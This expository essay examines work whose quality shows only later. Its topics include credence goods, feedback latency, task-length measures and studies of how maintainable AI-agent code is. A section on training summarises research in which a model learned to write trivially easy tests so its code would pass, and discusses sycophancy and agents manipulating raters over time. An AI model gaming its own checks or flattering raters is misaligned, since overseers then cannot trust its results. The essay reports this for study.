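# Tasks whose quality is revealed only by delayed consequences

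## What it means for quality to show only later

A delayed-quality task is one where the best judgment available at delivery is a poor guide to how good the work turns out to be. Medical treatment, investment advice, research plans and code that other people will maintain are all like this to some degree. For example, two programmers each write a patch (a change to an existing program) to add the same missing function, and both patches pass the same tests. The next year, equally able programmers make the same further change on top of each patch, and it works on one but fails on the other.

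Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) produced many such pairs in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, though they ran the second task immediately instead of waiting a year. In one pair, written in the Go programming language, a function had to record the latest "heartbeat", a periodic signal that a component is still running. The human's code stored the heartbeat whenever no error had occurred. The version by a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code by itself, returned without storing anything. No existing test caught the difference. After the follow-on change, the program built on the agent's version returned an empty heartbeat date and failed its new test.

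To get many such comparisons, Patel and colleagues removed the bodies of functions in real projects, had an agent write new ones, and kept only those that passed every test the original code passed. An agent then tried to resolve a real issue from the project's history twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent code. It succeeded less often on the agent code in 12 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark, by at most 13.1 percentage points. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are no longer the strongest. The usual measures of the first patch's complexity and verbosity did not predict which follow-on tasks would fail, so a reviewer using them would not have identified the bad patches.

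It is less clear how common the heartbeat kind of failure is. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three successive changes from 50 Python projects. They had agents make each later change both on top of the developers' earlier patches and on top of the agent's own earlier work. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work, but two-thirds of the programs they inherited from themselves already failed tests belonging to earlier changes. The disadvantage disappeared where the inherited program passed all those tests and had not already solved the next task by accident. In those cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 better. Most of the disadvantage therefore came from faults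 that a fuller set of tests would have exposed at delivery. A fault that an ordinary test would catch is not a case of delayed quality, even if nobody ran the test, because the definition depends on the best judgment available rather than the judgment somebody happened to make.

An immediate rating is a judgment of the work at or shortly after delivery, whether it comes from a person, a test or a model. Final quality is how good the work proves once its relevant consequences have occurred. Final quality depends partly on what happens to the work after delivery, so even a very good inspector at delivery can only forecast it. If nobody ever touches the heartbeat code again, for example, the omission may do no harm, and the two patches end up equally good. The time between delivery and the relevant consequences, called the feedback latency, varies a great deal from one kind of work to another.

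### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have long sorted goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothing, which a shopper can judge by looking before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, such as repair services, which a buyer may be unable to judge even after use.

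*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a survey by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), describes a car that needs only an adjustment to its motor. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine instead, the car runs and its owner notices no difference. The owner can see whether the problem is gone, but not whether the repair was larger than necessary. The owner may not even know whether the mechanic did the work on the bill, which is the reason for the old advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. A patient or a stranger taking a taxi across an unfamiliar city is in much the same position.

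The term has since acquired two meanings, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces both to Darby and Karni. In the first, buyers do not know what they need but do observe how much good the purchase does them, as with the car. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, even afterwards, except at great expense. Standard examples of the second are organic food and tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins.

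Delayed-quality work overlaps with both experience and credence goods. As with wine, the evidence comes after purchase. But a buyer can judge wine by drinking it, whereas a program with the heartbeat fault can run for months while its users remain satisfied. As with an engine repair, the customer can't tell good work from bad on the day. But the mechanic knows what the car needs, and a second, honest mechanic could tell the owner the same afternoon. With delayed-quality work, a second expert may not help, because the seller and every other expert can be nearly as ignorant as the buyer. Organic food shows that a credence good need not involve delay, since an inspector could have checked the farm at the time and the shopper learns nothing by waiting.

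The nearest existing name for this kind of quality is "time-dependent attributes", from marketing research. Ang's thesis at the University of British Columbia, *The impact of the passage of time on consumer evaluation*, divided credence qualities into those that expert information can settle and those that become clear only as time passes after use. Ang, Gorn and Weinberg (1996) gave the second kind this name in *The evaluation of time-dependent attributes*.

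The thesis also reports an experiment on how people rate qualities they cannot yet judge. Ang had participants request a transaction from a home banking service and told them, either immediately or after a simulated month, whether the service had carried it out accurately. Good news led to higher ratings of the service's security and confidentiality when it came after the "month" than when it came immediately, and bad news led to lower ones. The timing did not affect ratings of the programming language behind the service, which an expert could have assessed immediately. The participants had learned nothing about security itself, but inferred it from the accuracy of a single transaction, which is also something people find out later. A simulated month is a poor substitute for a real one, but this kind of inference is familiar, and many immediate ratings of work whose quality shows only later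 probably rest on something like it.

An early signal, or surrogate, is anything people can measure soon and use in place of final quality. Early signals can be informative and are often all there is to go on, but they also change the behaviour of whoever is being judged. *Consumer Search and Public Policy* (Beales, Mazis and colleagues, 1980), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the example of a used-car buyer who judges the engine by the state of the bodywork. Dealers then have reason to spruce up the body and leave the engine alone. Some shoppers treat softness as a sign of fresh bread, and a baker can add chemicals that keep a loaf soft for days. The more buyers rely on a signal, the more sellers gain by working on the signal directly.

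### Reward, preference training and myopic training

Training an AI system can put the same kind of pressure on an early signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some procedure gives the attempt a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with high numbers become more likely. That number is the reward. It may come from a set of tests, a person or another model, and it need not match what the developers actually wanted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, use the standard term reward hacking for behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. When a task has several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning does not look at each reward separately. At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps it pushes the model to maximise the expected value of

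$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T,$$

where each $r$ is the reward at one step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An early action therefore earns credit for what it makes possible later on.

In preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare or score a model's answers. Developers usually fit a second model to predict those ratings, and its predictions serve as the first model's reward. The method suits conversation and advice, for which nobody can write a simple test. However, raters normally score an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the reward is an immediate rating. A model can raise that rating by being right or by agreeing with the rater. Farquhar and colleagues cite sycophancy, the habit of saying what users likely want to hear, as a product of such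 training.

Myopic training rewards each action only for what a rater or a test can judge at once. In the formula, this means setting $\gamma$ to zero, which leaves only $r_i$. Researchers have proposed it as a safety measure, because a system that earns credit for later rewards has a reason to interfere with its own later evaluations. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a language model in a two-step coding exercise. The model first wrote test cases, which earned reward if they were valid and correct, and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same right answer, so almost any code would pass. It earned a high measured reward but scored poorly on separate, high-quality tests. Training each step on its own removed the benefit of easy tests, and the resulting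 model wrote much better code despite a lower measured reward.

The paper also proves a general version of this result. At any given step, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control both its present and future states and rewards, while a myopically trained agent has an incentive to control only the present ones. A myopically trained model therefore gains nothing from manipulating its human raters over time, for example by building trust now to exploit later, but it can still gain by misleading them in its current answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cure sycophancy, and that a model might pursue long-term schemes for reasons that did not come from its reinforcement learning.

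A purely myopic model might plan badly, so MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) adds an overseer's approval to the reward for each step. This approval is a forecast of how much the step improves future prospects. The overseer may put great effort into the forecast, even running a prediction market or a research project. But the forecast should not use the actual outcome of the agent's action, because that would bring back the incentive the method is meant to remove.

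When the quality of work shows only later, the actual outcome is the best evidence of it. An overseer who failed to notice the unstored heartbeat would approve the patch, and its failure a year later would never affect the reward. Ordinary preference training usually leaves out later outcomes too, even without a rule excluding them, because raters give their scores long before the year is out. Farquhar and colleagues accept that training on immediate ratings may reduce performance. The size of the loss should depend on how poorly those ratings predict the eventual outcome, which differs from one kind of work to the next.

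Some in the industry already describe delay as a practical limit. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a conference talk, contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code, where checks are easy, with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions, where verification is weak or delayed. The company offers its own training environments as part of the remedy, which is a reason to read the contrast with some care. The abstract also treats code as easy to check, but easy checks on the heartbeat patch established only that it worked at the time.

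### What hides the quality

Even years of use do not always show how good a product is. Beales and colleagues give the example of home insulation. An owner might compare fuel bills from before and after the installation, but the weather and the price of fuel change every year. A family that moved in afterward has no earlier bills to compare. And if the house stays cold, the fault may lie with the material or with the person who installed it.

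Six obstacles recur, and a single piece of work may face several. Some work does its job now but creates extra work for whoever has to change it later, as with the heartbeat patch. Early signals can mislead, as when measurements improve soon after a medical treatment but the patient's later health does not. Chance variation, or noise, can swamp the difference between good and bad work, so an investor may wait many years to tell an adviser's skill from luck. People sometimes prefer the lesson or the advice that does them less good. Strategic and research decisions offer few trials and no comparison, because the people who make them usually decide once and cannot go back and try the alternative. In a project that runs over many sessions, many steps share one result, so even a plain failure doesn't show which of them caused it.

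## Feedback latency, task length and verifiability are three different properties

People who call a task hard to evaluate may mean that evidence of its quality arrives late, that the task takes a long time, or that there is no agreed way to check the result. These are separate properties, but researchers have sometimes set out to measure one and measured another instead.

A curve makes feedback latency exact. Take a large batch of similar pieces of work, and let $t$ be the time since delivery. At each $t$, someone gives every piece the best judgment that the available information and methods allow. Let $r(t)$ be the correlation, across the batch, between those judgments and final quality. A correlation of 0 means that the judgments are no guide, and 1 means that they track final quality perfectly. The feedback latency at a chosen level $c$ is the first time at which the curve reaches that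 level:

$$L_c = \min\{t \ge 0 : r(t) \ge c\}.$$

For a delayed-quality task, $r(0)$ is low.

Suppose a company wants to grade 1,000 patches, using invented numbers. Faults that a reviewer can see at delivery account for 16% of the variation in final quality. How well the code takes its first change, six months later, accounts for 48%, and how well it survives a redesign after three years accounts for 36%. If these three parts are independent and the reviewer weighs the evidence ideally, the correlation $r(t)$ between the reviewer's grade and final quality satisfies $r(t)^2 =$ the share of the variation revealed by time $t$. The correlation is therefore 0.4 at delivery, 0.8 after six months and 1 after three years. A manager who needs a correlation of 0.7 has to wait six months and one who needs 0.9 has to wait three years, so a latency figure means little unless it states the correlation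 required.

The curve also depends on the batch. If the company throws out every patch with a visible fault, the remaining patches differ less in what a reviewer can see, so $r(0)$ falls even though the reviewers are as good as before.

### A forecast, a proof, a poem and a strategy

The three properties can occur in almost any combination.

| Work | Task length | Feedback latency | Agreed check |
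|---|---|---|---|
| One-line forecast about 2030 | Minutes | Years | Yes, in 2030 |
| Month-long proof written for a proof-checking program | A month | Minutes | Yes |
| Poem | Hours or days | Readers react at once | None |
| Company strategy | Weeks | Years, perhaps forever | Only in part |

If the forecaster words the forecast carefully, nobody will dispute in 2030 whether it came true. The proof is a much bigger job, but a computer can confirm within minutes that each step follows from the one before. (Whether the theorem was worth proving is a separate matter, and may take mathematicians decades to decide.)

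Two careful readers can disagree about the poem, and no later event will settle the dispute. The poem has no latency as the curve defines it, because there is no agreed final quality to compare anyone's judgment against. The strategy does have a final quality, which is how much better the company did than it would have done under another plan. But the company never sees the other plan carried out. The strategy's $r(t)$ may rise for some years and then level off at, say, 0.5, in which case the latency at any higher level is infinite.

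### Elliott Jaques and the time-span of discretion

In the 1950s the psychologist Elliott Jaques, a consultant to the British metal-parts maker Glacier Metals, was looking for a fair basis for pay. The firm's schemes for grading jobs tended to break down in disputes. Jaques held that the real burden of a job is the judgment it requires. Nobody can measure that directly, so he measured how long a person could use that judgment before a superior would step in, and called this the time-span of discretion.

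The original version measured time up to the "review point". Laner, Crossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, an evaluation from the University of California, Berkeley, explain that this was the time by which slightly substandard work would have piled up enough for the manager to notice, not the date of a formal review. Often the manager would learn of it indirectly, when customers complained, another department reported delays or more of the product than usual came back for rework.

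One of Jaques's examples is a clerk who checks invoices. The manager at first cannot say how many a day would be too few, but the analyst helps narrow the expected rate to between 30 and 35. A clerk who slips to 28 or 29 will be only 10 to 20 invoices behind after two working weeks. The manager may just notice by then, but needs another week or two to be certain that something is wrong. The review point is therefore about four weeks after the clerk began to slow down, and that delay is effectively a feedback latency.

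Review points were laborious to establish, and in a 1964 handbook Jaques replaced them with the "targeted completion time", the date by which the manager expects the task to be finished. The time-span became the interval between assigning a task and that date, so it now measured task length, or at least scheduled length, instead of latency.

The two would agree if faults always showed by the due date. Laner and colleagues remark that slightly poor quality generally comes to light later than a slightly slow pace, sometimes much later. A manager can see that work is late because it isn't finished on the due date. If the invoice clerk kept up the pace by checking carelessly, the manager would still have 30 to 35 checked invoices a day and no reason to worry until a wrong payment surfaced.

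Laner and colleagues considered this substitution the least harmful of Jaques's revisions. They objected more to the new practice of grading a whole job by its longest task. In the handbook, Jaques credited a plant manager with tasks of two, three and five years, all in planning and new equipment. In the main part of that job, running the plant, the Berkeley team found no task longer than a year and a half. An interviewer who overlooked the planning work would get the level of the job wrong by at least 70%.

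Laner and colleagues also found that the time-span method worked badly for wage earners. Glacier's own workers refused to let it replace their existing pay scheme, even on trial. Equally competent analysts measured different time-spans for the same jobs. Jaques's main evidence had been that people in jobs with the same time-span name similar sums as fair pay, but among wage earners those sums varied widely. Laner and colleagues suggest that people expect pay to reflect effort, qualifications and ingenuity as well as discretion. Targeted completion times were also hard to find for many of these jobs, so an analyst could end up using due dates for managers and review points for clerks, though both were supposed to be measured on the same scale. They still considered the time-span a valuable tool, with no serious competitor, for jobs above the wage-earning level.

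### Effective horizon length and METR's time horizon

Similar mixtures turn up in AI forecasting. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report that estimated when AI would transform the economy from the amount of computation needed to train it. The estimate had the form

$$\text{training computation} = F \cdot H \cdot K P^{\alpha},$$

where $P$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training samples a model of that size needs, and $F$ is the computation the model uses per "subjective second", roughly the experience a person gets through in a second. $H$ is the effective horizon length. Cotra defined it as how much data the model must process, on average, to tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model has made its performance better or worse. Since $H$ multiplies everything else, raising it from a second to an hour makes training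 3,600 times as expensive.

The effective horizon $H$ grows with both delay and noise. A task that takes 100 hours and ends in a clear score has an $H$ of about 100 hours. So does a one-hour task whose score is so noisy that only the average of 100 attempts is informative. But 100 copies of a model can make the one-hour attempts in parallel and finish in an hour, while extra copies can't shorten the 100-hour task. Waiting alone may not increase $H$, because a model that writes a forecast about 2030 and then sits idle processes only a few minutes of data, however many years pass before anyone can score the forecast.

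Cotra's forecast has dated for a different reason. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, reports that Cotra underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. That error concerns how quickly computation becomes available and does not show how much of it a task with late results requires.

The time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is a purer measure, and what it measures is task length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks while METR times them, and AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In one convenient form,

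$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (x/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $x$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At $x = h$ the model succeeds half the time, and $h$ is its 50% time horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

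The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, changing 27 hours to about 62 or about 12.

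Real work may also be harder than benchmark tasks of the same length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success, estimated from METR's trend and a broader index of capabilities, with horizons that OpenAI and Google had reported for work inside the companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Delayed feedback might contribute, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of unclear instructions or stricter standards.

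A 27-hour horizon is a large achievement, but it covers only work that METR could grade promptly. It gives little indication of how well a model would do on a ten-minute decision whose result arrives in five years. METR did include some tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The evaluation-design test lacked an automatic check, but its feedback was immediate, because staff rated the proposals without waiting to see how the evaluations performed in use.

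Newsroom America also notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is "ill-defined or slow to confirm", as in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly says that tasks with harder-to-verify answers may have missed the recent speedup. But ill-defined success and slow confirmation call for different remedies. A company that trains a model to write poems has to decide whose taste counts, and can then collect ratings the same day. If it trains the model to make forecasts about 2030, it already knows how to score them but has to wait for the outcomes.

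### What it costs to wait

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat feedback latency as part of the price of checking. In their model, the cost for a human to verify a task is

$$c_H = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}}{S},$$

where $w$ is the expert's wage, $t_{fb}$ is the time until the truth about the outcome reveals itself, and $S$ is the expert's stock of experience. The latency can be milliseconds for an error that a compiler reports, or years for a venture capital investment. Verification is affordable if $c_H$ is below a budget $B$, the most anyone would pay for safety on that task. Put differently, the latency has to be shorter than $BS/w$. Catalini and colleagues then ask whether a machine can do the task for less than a human wage, and the two conditions together divide all work into four zones.

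| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. A loss of human experience moves them from left to right. Catalini and colleagues expect this loss because automation removes the routine work that junior staff learn from. Both shifts enlarge the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms have reason to use AI systems whose output nobody can afford to check.

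The formula counts waiting time as paid time, which it need not be. An expert who earns \$100 an hour might spend two hours on a patch and then do other things for a year until the results are in. The wages for the patch come to \$200, but with $S$ set to 1 and a year counted as 2,000 working hours, the formula gives \$200,000.

Catalini and colleagues anticipate this. They describe verification as the "duration of liability", the period in which an error can remain undetected, and give the example of a venture capital partner who is liable for an investment over many years. Liability is a real cost that grows with time, but a partner with twenty investments is liable for all of them at once, and charging a full wage for each would count the same hours twenty times. The wage is also an odd measure of liability, which depends on how much damage an undetected error can do.

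A more natural formula would keep the two costs apart:

$$c = w h + p\, d\, t_{fb},$$

where $h$ is the hours actually spent checking, $p$ is the chance that a fault slips through, and $d$ is the damage it does per day until someone finds it. Say the chance is 5%. If the patch is for a hobby website where a fault costs \$10 a day, a year's exposure comes to about \$180, and the total is around \$380. For a bank that loses \$10,000 a day, the exposure is about \$182,500. The original formula puts both at \$200,000, which is close for the bank and about 500 times too high for the website. If the website's owner would pay \$2,000 for a safe patch, the change of formula moves the work from the Runaway Risk Zone to the Safe Industrial Zone. (These numbers are invented too, and some faults do all their damage at once, in which case finding them a month sooner saves nothing.)

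Crossman had proposed something closer to this in 1969. According to Laner and colleagues, Crossman measured responsibility by the total resources, in money, staff time and equipment, that a subordinate may commit before the manager checks for mistakes. A short wait can therefore score higher than a long one if more resources are at stake.

Dividing by experience is also doubtful. Catalini and colleagues reason that an expert can shorten the effective wait by intuiting or simulating how a slow task will turn out. Experts often can predict this, but their foresight raises the start of the $r(t)$ curve and does not shrink the time axis. Under the formula, enough experience makes any delay negligible. But in the 1,000-patch example, how well the code survives its redesign might depend on what customers ask for in three years. If so, no reviewer can get above 0.8 at delivery, even one who foresees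 every difficulty with the first change.

The formula also has no separate term for verifiability. Instead, Catalini and colleagues let the latency go to infinity when humans cannot inspect an AI system's reasoning, which treats unverifiable quality as an extreme case of delayed feedback. This may work for the company strategy, but not for a poem, because there is no truth about its quality for time to reveal.

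*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, has the opposite gap, because its criteria for checks leave out latency. It grades checks by scalability, faithfulness and robustness, or roughly whether a check can run in large numbers, reflects what the user wanted, and holds up when a model trains against it. It compares automated tests, written rubrics, users' own reactions and AI agents as sources of reward, and finds that well-targeted checks can suppress reward hacking. Faithfulness does not fully cover latency. A test that passes the heartbeat patch is unfaithful, but a perfectly faithful check can still take a year to return a result, and a developer who needs a reward for the model this afternoon cannot use it.

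### Whether better models shorten the wait

Tasks sometimes look uncheckable only because the attempts are so bad. If every attempt at reproducing an experiment fails completely, they all score zero on a list of fourteen requirements, and the list can't be used to rank them. Once some attempts meet five requirements and others nine, the same list is a useful check. Better models can also make checking easier by writing tests, finding counterexamples and putting proofs into a form that a computer can verify. However, *The Verification Horizon* cautions that no fixed reward stays effective as models get stronger, so the checks have to improve too.

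This is a good argument about verifiability but only a partial one about latency. A better reviewer can see at delivery some of what used to emerge only later. In the patch example, suppose a new model can predict half of the trouble that the first change would have exposed. The share of variation visible at delivery rises from 16% to 40%, and $r(0)$ from 0.4 to about 0.63, but a manager who wants 0.7 still waits six months. If the model predicted all of that trouble, $r(0)$ would reach 0.8 and this manager would not have to wait. A manager who wants 0.9 would still wait three years, because the remaining variation depends on things that have not happened yet.

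The company also needs to know whether the new reviewer is better. It can test the reviewer on old patches with known outcomes, provided the model has not already been exposed to those outcomes. For a new kind of work, there is no such record. Asking a second AI system to confirm the first one's judgment is quick, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots, so that measured verification improves while actual quality gets worse.

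Better models can show sooner whether work was good when the event that reveals its quality is itself a piece of work they can do early, like the follow-on change to the heartbeat patch. A company could have agents try a dozen plausible changes overnight on every patch it receives, though it would still have to guess which changes its customers will want.

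## Software: the cost of bad code appears when it is changed

A test checks what a program does now, while maintainability concerns changes that nobody has requested yet. The international standard ISO 25010 defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a system to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new circumstances. Maintenance accounts for around 70% of the total cost of software, according to an analysis by Boehm cited in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026).

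Programmers use the term technical debt for design shortcuts that save time now but make later changes slower. Suppose a programmer copies a block of code into five places instead of writing one shared function. This saves two hours, but each later change to the block takes an extra half hour. After four changes the saving is gone, and after twenty the team is eight hours behind. If nobody changes the block, the shortcut was a good decision. A reviewer can see the five copies on the first day but can only guess how many times the block will be changed.

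Programmers estimate the debt in advance with static metrics, which they compute from a program's text without running it. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no branches scores 1, and each simple "if" adds 1. Other metrics count statements, penalise nested conditions, or detect "code smells", patterns such as duplicated blocks that often mean trouble later. These metrics are easy to compute and available immediately, so they are attractive as early signals, but they are useful here only if they predict how much work the next change will take.

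### One change later, on human code and on agent code

The heartbeat example came from CodeThread, the framework that Patel and colleagues built to measure that cost directly. It has an agent make the same change to the developers' functions and to its own rewritten versions. Each comparison starts from an existing benchmark task, which consists of a real issue from a project's history, the developers' fix and a set of tests. In the first task, the agent rewrites the functions from a description written by a language model. The original issue and its tests then become the second task.

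Besides passing the tests that the developers' version passed, the agent's functions must still fail all the tests for the second task, because an agent that has already fixed the issue by accident has nothing left to do. This filter removes a lot. Patel and colleagues began with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. GLM 4.7 ended up with 704 usable tasks, and only 406 were usable for all four models. Converted from percentages into counts, the results on those 406 were:

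| Model | Second tasks solved on human code | Second tasks solved on its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 |

Across all four models, the success rate was about 5.5 percentage points lower on agent code than on human code. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer changes that often span several files. It solved 117 of 259 tasks there on human code and 83 on its own code.

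Agent code did as well as human code or better in four of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark, but three of these involve very few tasks. On FeatBench, a benchmark of new features with only 16 tasks, Claude's gain of 6.2 points is one task, GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points is two, and MiniMax tied. GPT-5 gained one task out of 32 on another benchmark and two out of 259 on a third. GPT-5's even result overall is harder to dismiss. Patel and colleagues suggest that its small gains may reflect a low ceiling, since it solved the fewest tasks on human code. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of these differences are luck. The size of the gap may also be quite different for current models.

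The size of the drop seems to depend on the kind of second task. On average, success fell by 4.1 points for the 210 bug fixes, 6.3 points for the 104 new features, 6.8 points for the 22 tasks that combined features and refactoring, and 8.2 points for the 70 refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Refactoring may force an agent to deal with more of the code it inherits, which would explain this ordering, though 70 tasks are not many.

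Patel and colleagues then looked at the 454 cases in which only one version led to success. The human code won 64% of them. They fitted a regression to the 405 cases with complete data to see what distinguished the human code's wins from the agent code's. The static metrics of the first patch did not predict which version won. The human code tended to win where the agent code had needed a longer second patch, but reviewers don't yet have the second patch when they review the first.

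The clearest warning sign in the first patch was a change in how the code handled invalid input or errors. With such a change, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 83% higher. In one program, the developers' function returned zero when an operation failed, which signaled the rest of the program to stop. The agent's version printed certain errors and continued. In another, the agent gave a menu option a "disabled" property that the original lacked, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box, and all nine tests for the next task failed.

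Such differences explain only part of the gap. A language model examined 262 of the failures on agent code, traced 54 of them to a difference in the first patch, and classified most of the rest as unrelated to it. The tests may also account for some of the gap. They come from the project's history and were written to work with the developers' functions, so a test may require a particular type of error that the original code happened to produce. If other parts of the program rely on that error, the agent's version has a real defect, but if only the test does, the failure is weak evidence about maintainability.

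### One change later, by a person

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using AI to write code affects how easily other developers can change it later. In late 2024, volunteers, nearly all of them professional developers, added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. Another 75 developers then each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also had almost the same test coverage and felt about equally productive.

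The trial found no reliable harm, but it could easily have missed some. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on AI-assisted code. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of the participants across both phases took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. Some spent far longer setting up Java than making the change, and one participant said the change had probably taken less than five minutes.

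The trial also left out anyone who did not produce a working solution. Of the 225 developers assigned to the second phase, 150 did not submit a valid solution, often because they never started. The comparison of times therefore omits any program so confusing that its new owner gave up.

Borg and colleagues assigned the programs to the second group of developers at random, but they let the first group, who wrote the programs, work as they preferred, with or without AI. The AI users were slightly more likely to be beginners in Java. A second, Bayesian analysis adjusted for this and also found no clear effect of AI use on the time the next developer needed. But it found that code from habitual AI users scored about 0.1 points higher on CodeHealth, a ten-point static metric, even after the next developer had changed it. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works. The company's earlier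 studies link the score to maintenance costs, but a difference of 0.1 is too small to matter much to the next developer.

The two experiments measured different things:

| | Patel and colleagues | Borg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first version | An agent alone, or the project's developers | A developer with an AI assistant, or one without |
| Who extended it | The same agent in both cases | A new developer without AI |
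| Further changes | One | One |
| Main result measured | Whether the next change passes its tests | Time taken, among those who finished |

Their results are therefore compatible. A developer who uses an assistant can correct its code while writing, and a person who inherits the code may notice a strange default and fix it. Agents rarely did this in CodeThread. In 86% of the 262 failures, the difference the agent had introduced in the first patch remained after the second. Neither experiment had people extend code that an agent had written alone. Patel and colleagues considered doing so but would have needed many developers. Both experiments stop after one further change, whereas benchmarks such as SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI continue for many.

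### Months after the merge

Open-source projects keep a public record of every change, so researchers can follow code after a project merges it into its main version. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files that agents had created with 508 that people had created in the same 100 projects during the same period, following each file for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the human files, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 12% of the changes to the agents' files and 17% of those to the human files. People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files.

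Fewer changes may mean that the code is stable, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also avoid code they find hard to understand, and that some of the files may hardly be used. Code can also go unchanged because nobody has noticed a fault in it. The function that failed to store the heartbeat would count as stable until someone discovered the problem.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones overall, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes and security fixes, was 46% higher for the agent-written lines. The maintenance burden of agent code varied greatly between projects, and tended to be about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of merges that went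 unreviewed. Review may well prevent some of this burden, but projects that skip it may also be careless in other ways.

A third study, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), had more favourable results. It followed 26,283 merged pull requests (submitted changes that a project has accepted) for 90 days each. None of the five agents studied imposed a measurably higher maintenance burden per line than human contributors to the same projects. Projects undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people, and changes by Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, about 1.3 times as often.

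Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of method. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 analyses of how long 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects lasted, varying choices such as what to count as a change. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and hardly any choice of method reversed this. The result for Devin depended on the method. When the analysis treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. That fell to 3 when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together, no more than Rahman and colleagues got by shuffling the labels at random. The allowance matters because a developer's single decision to delete a 1,000-line file would otherwise count as a thousand independent events.

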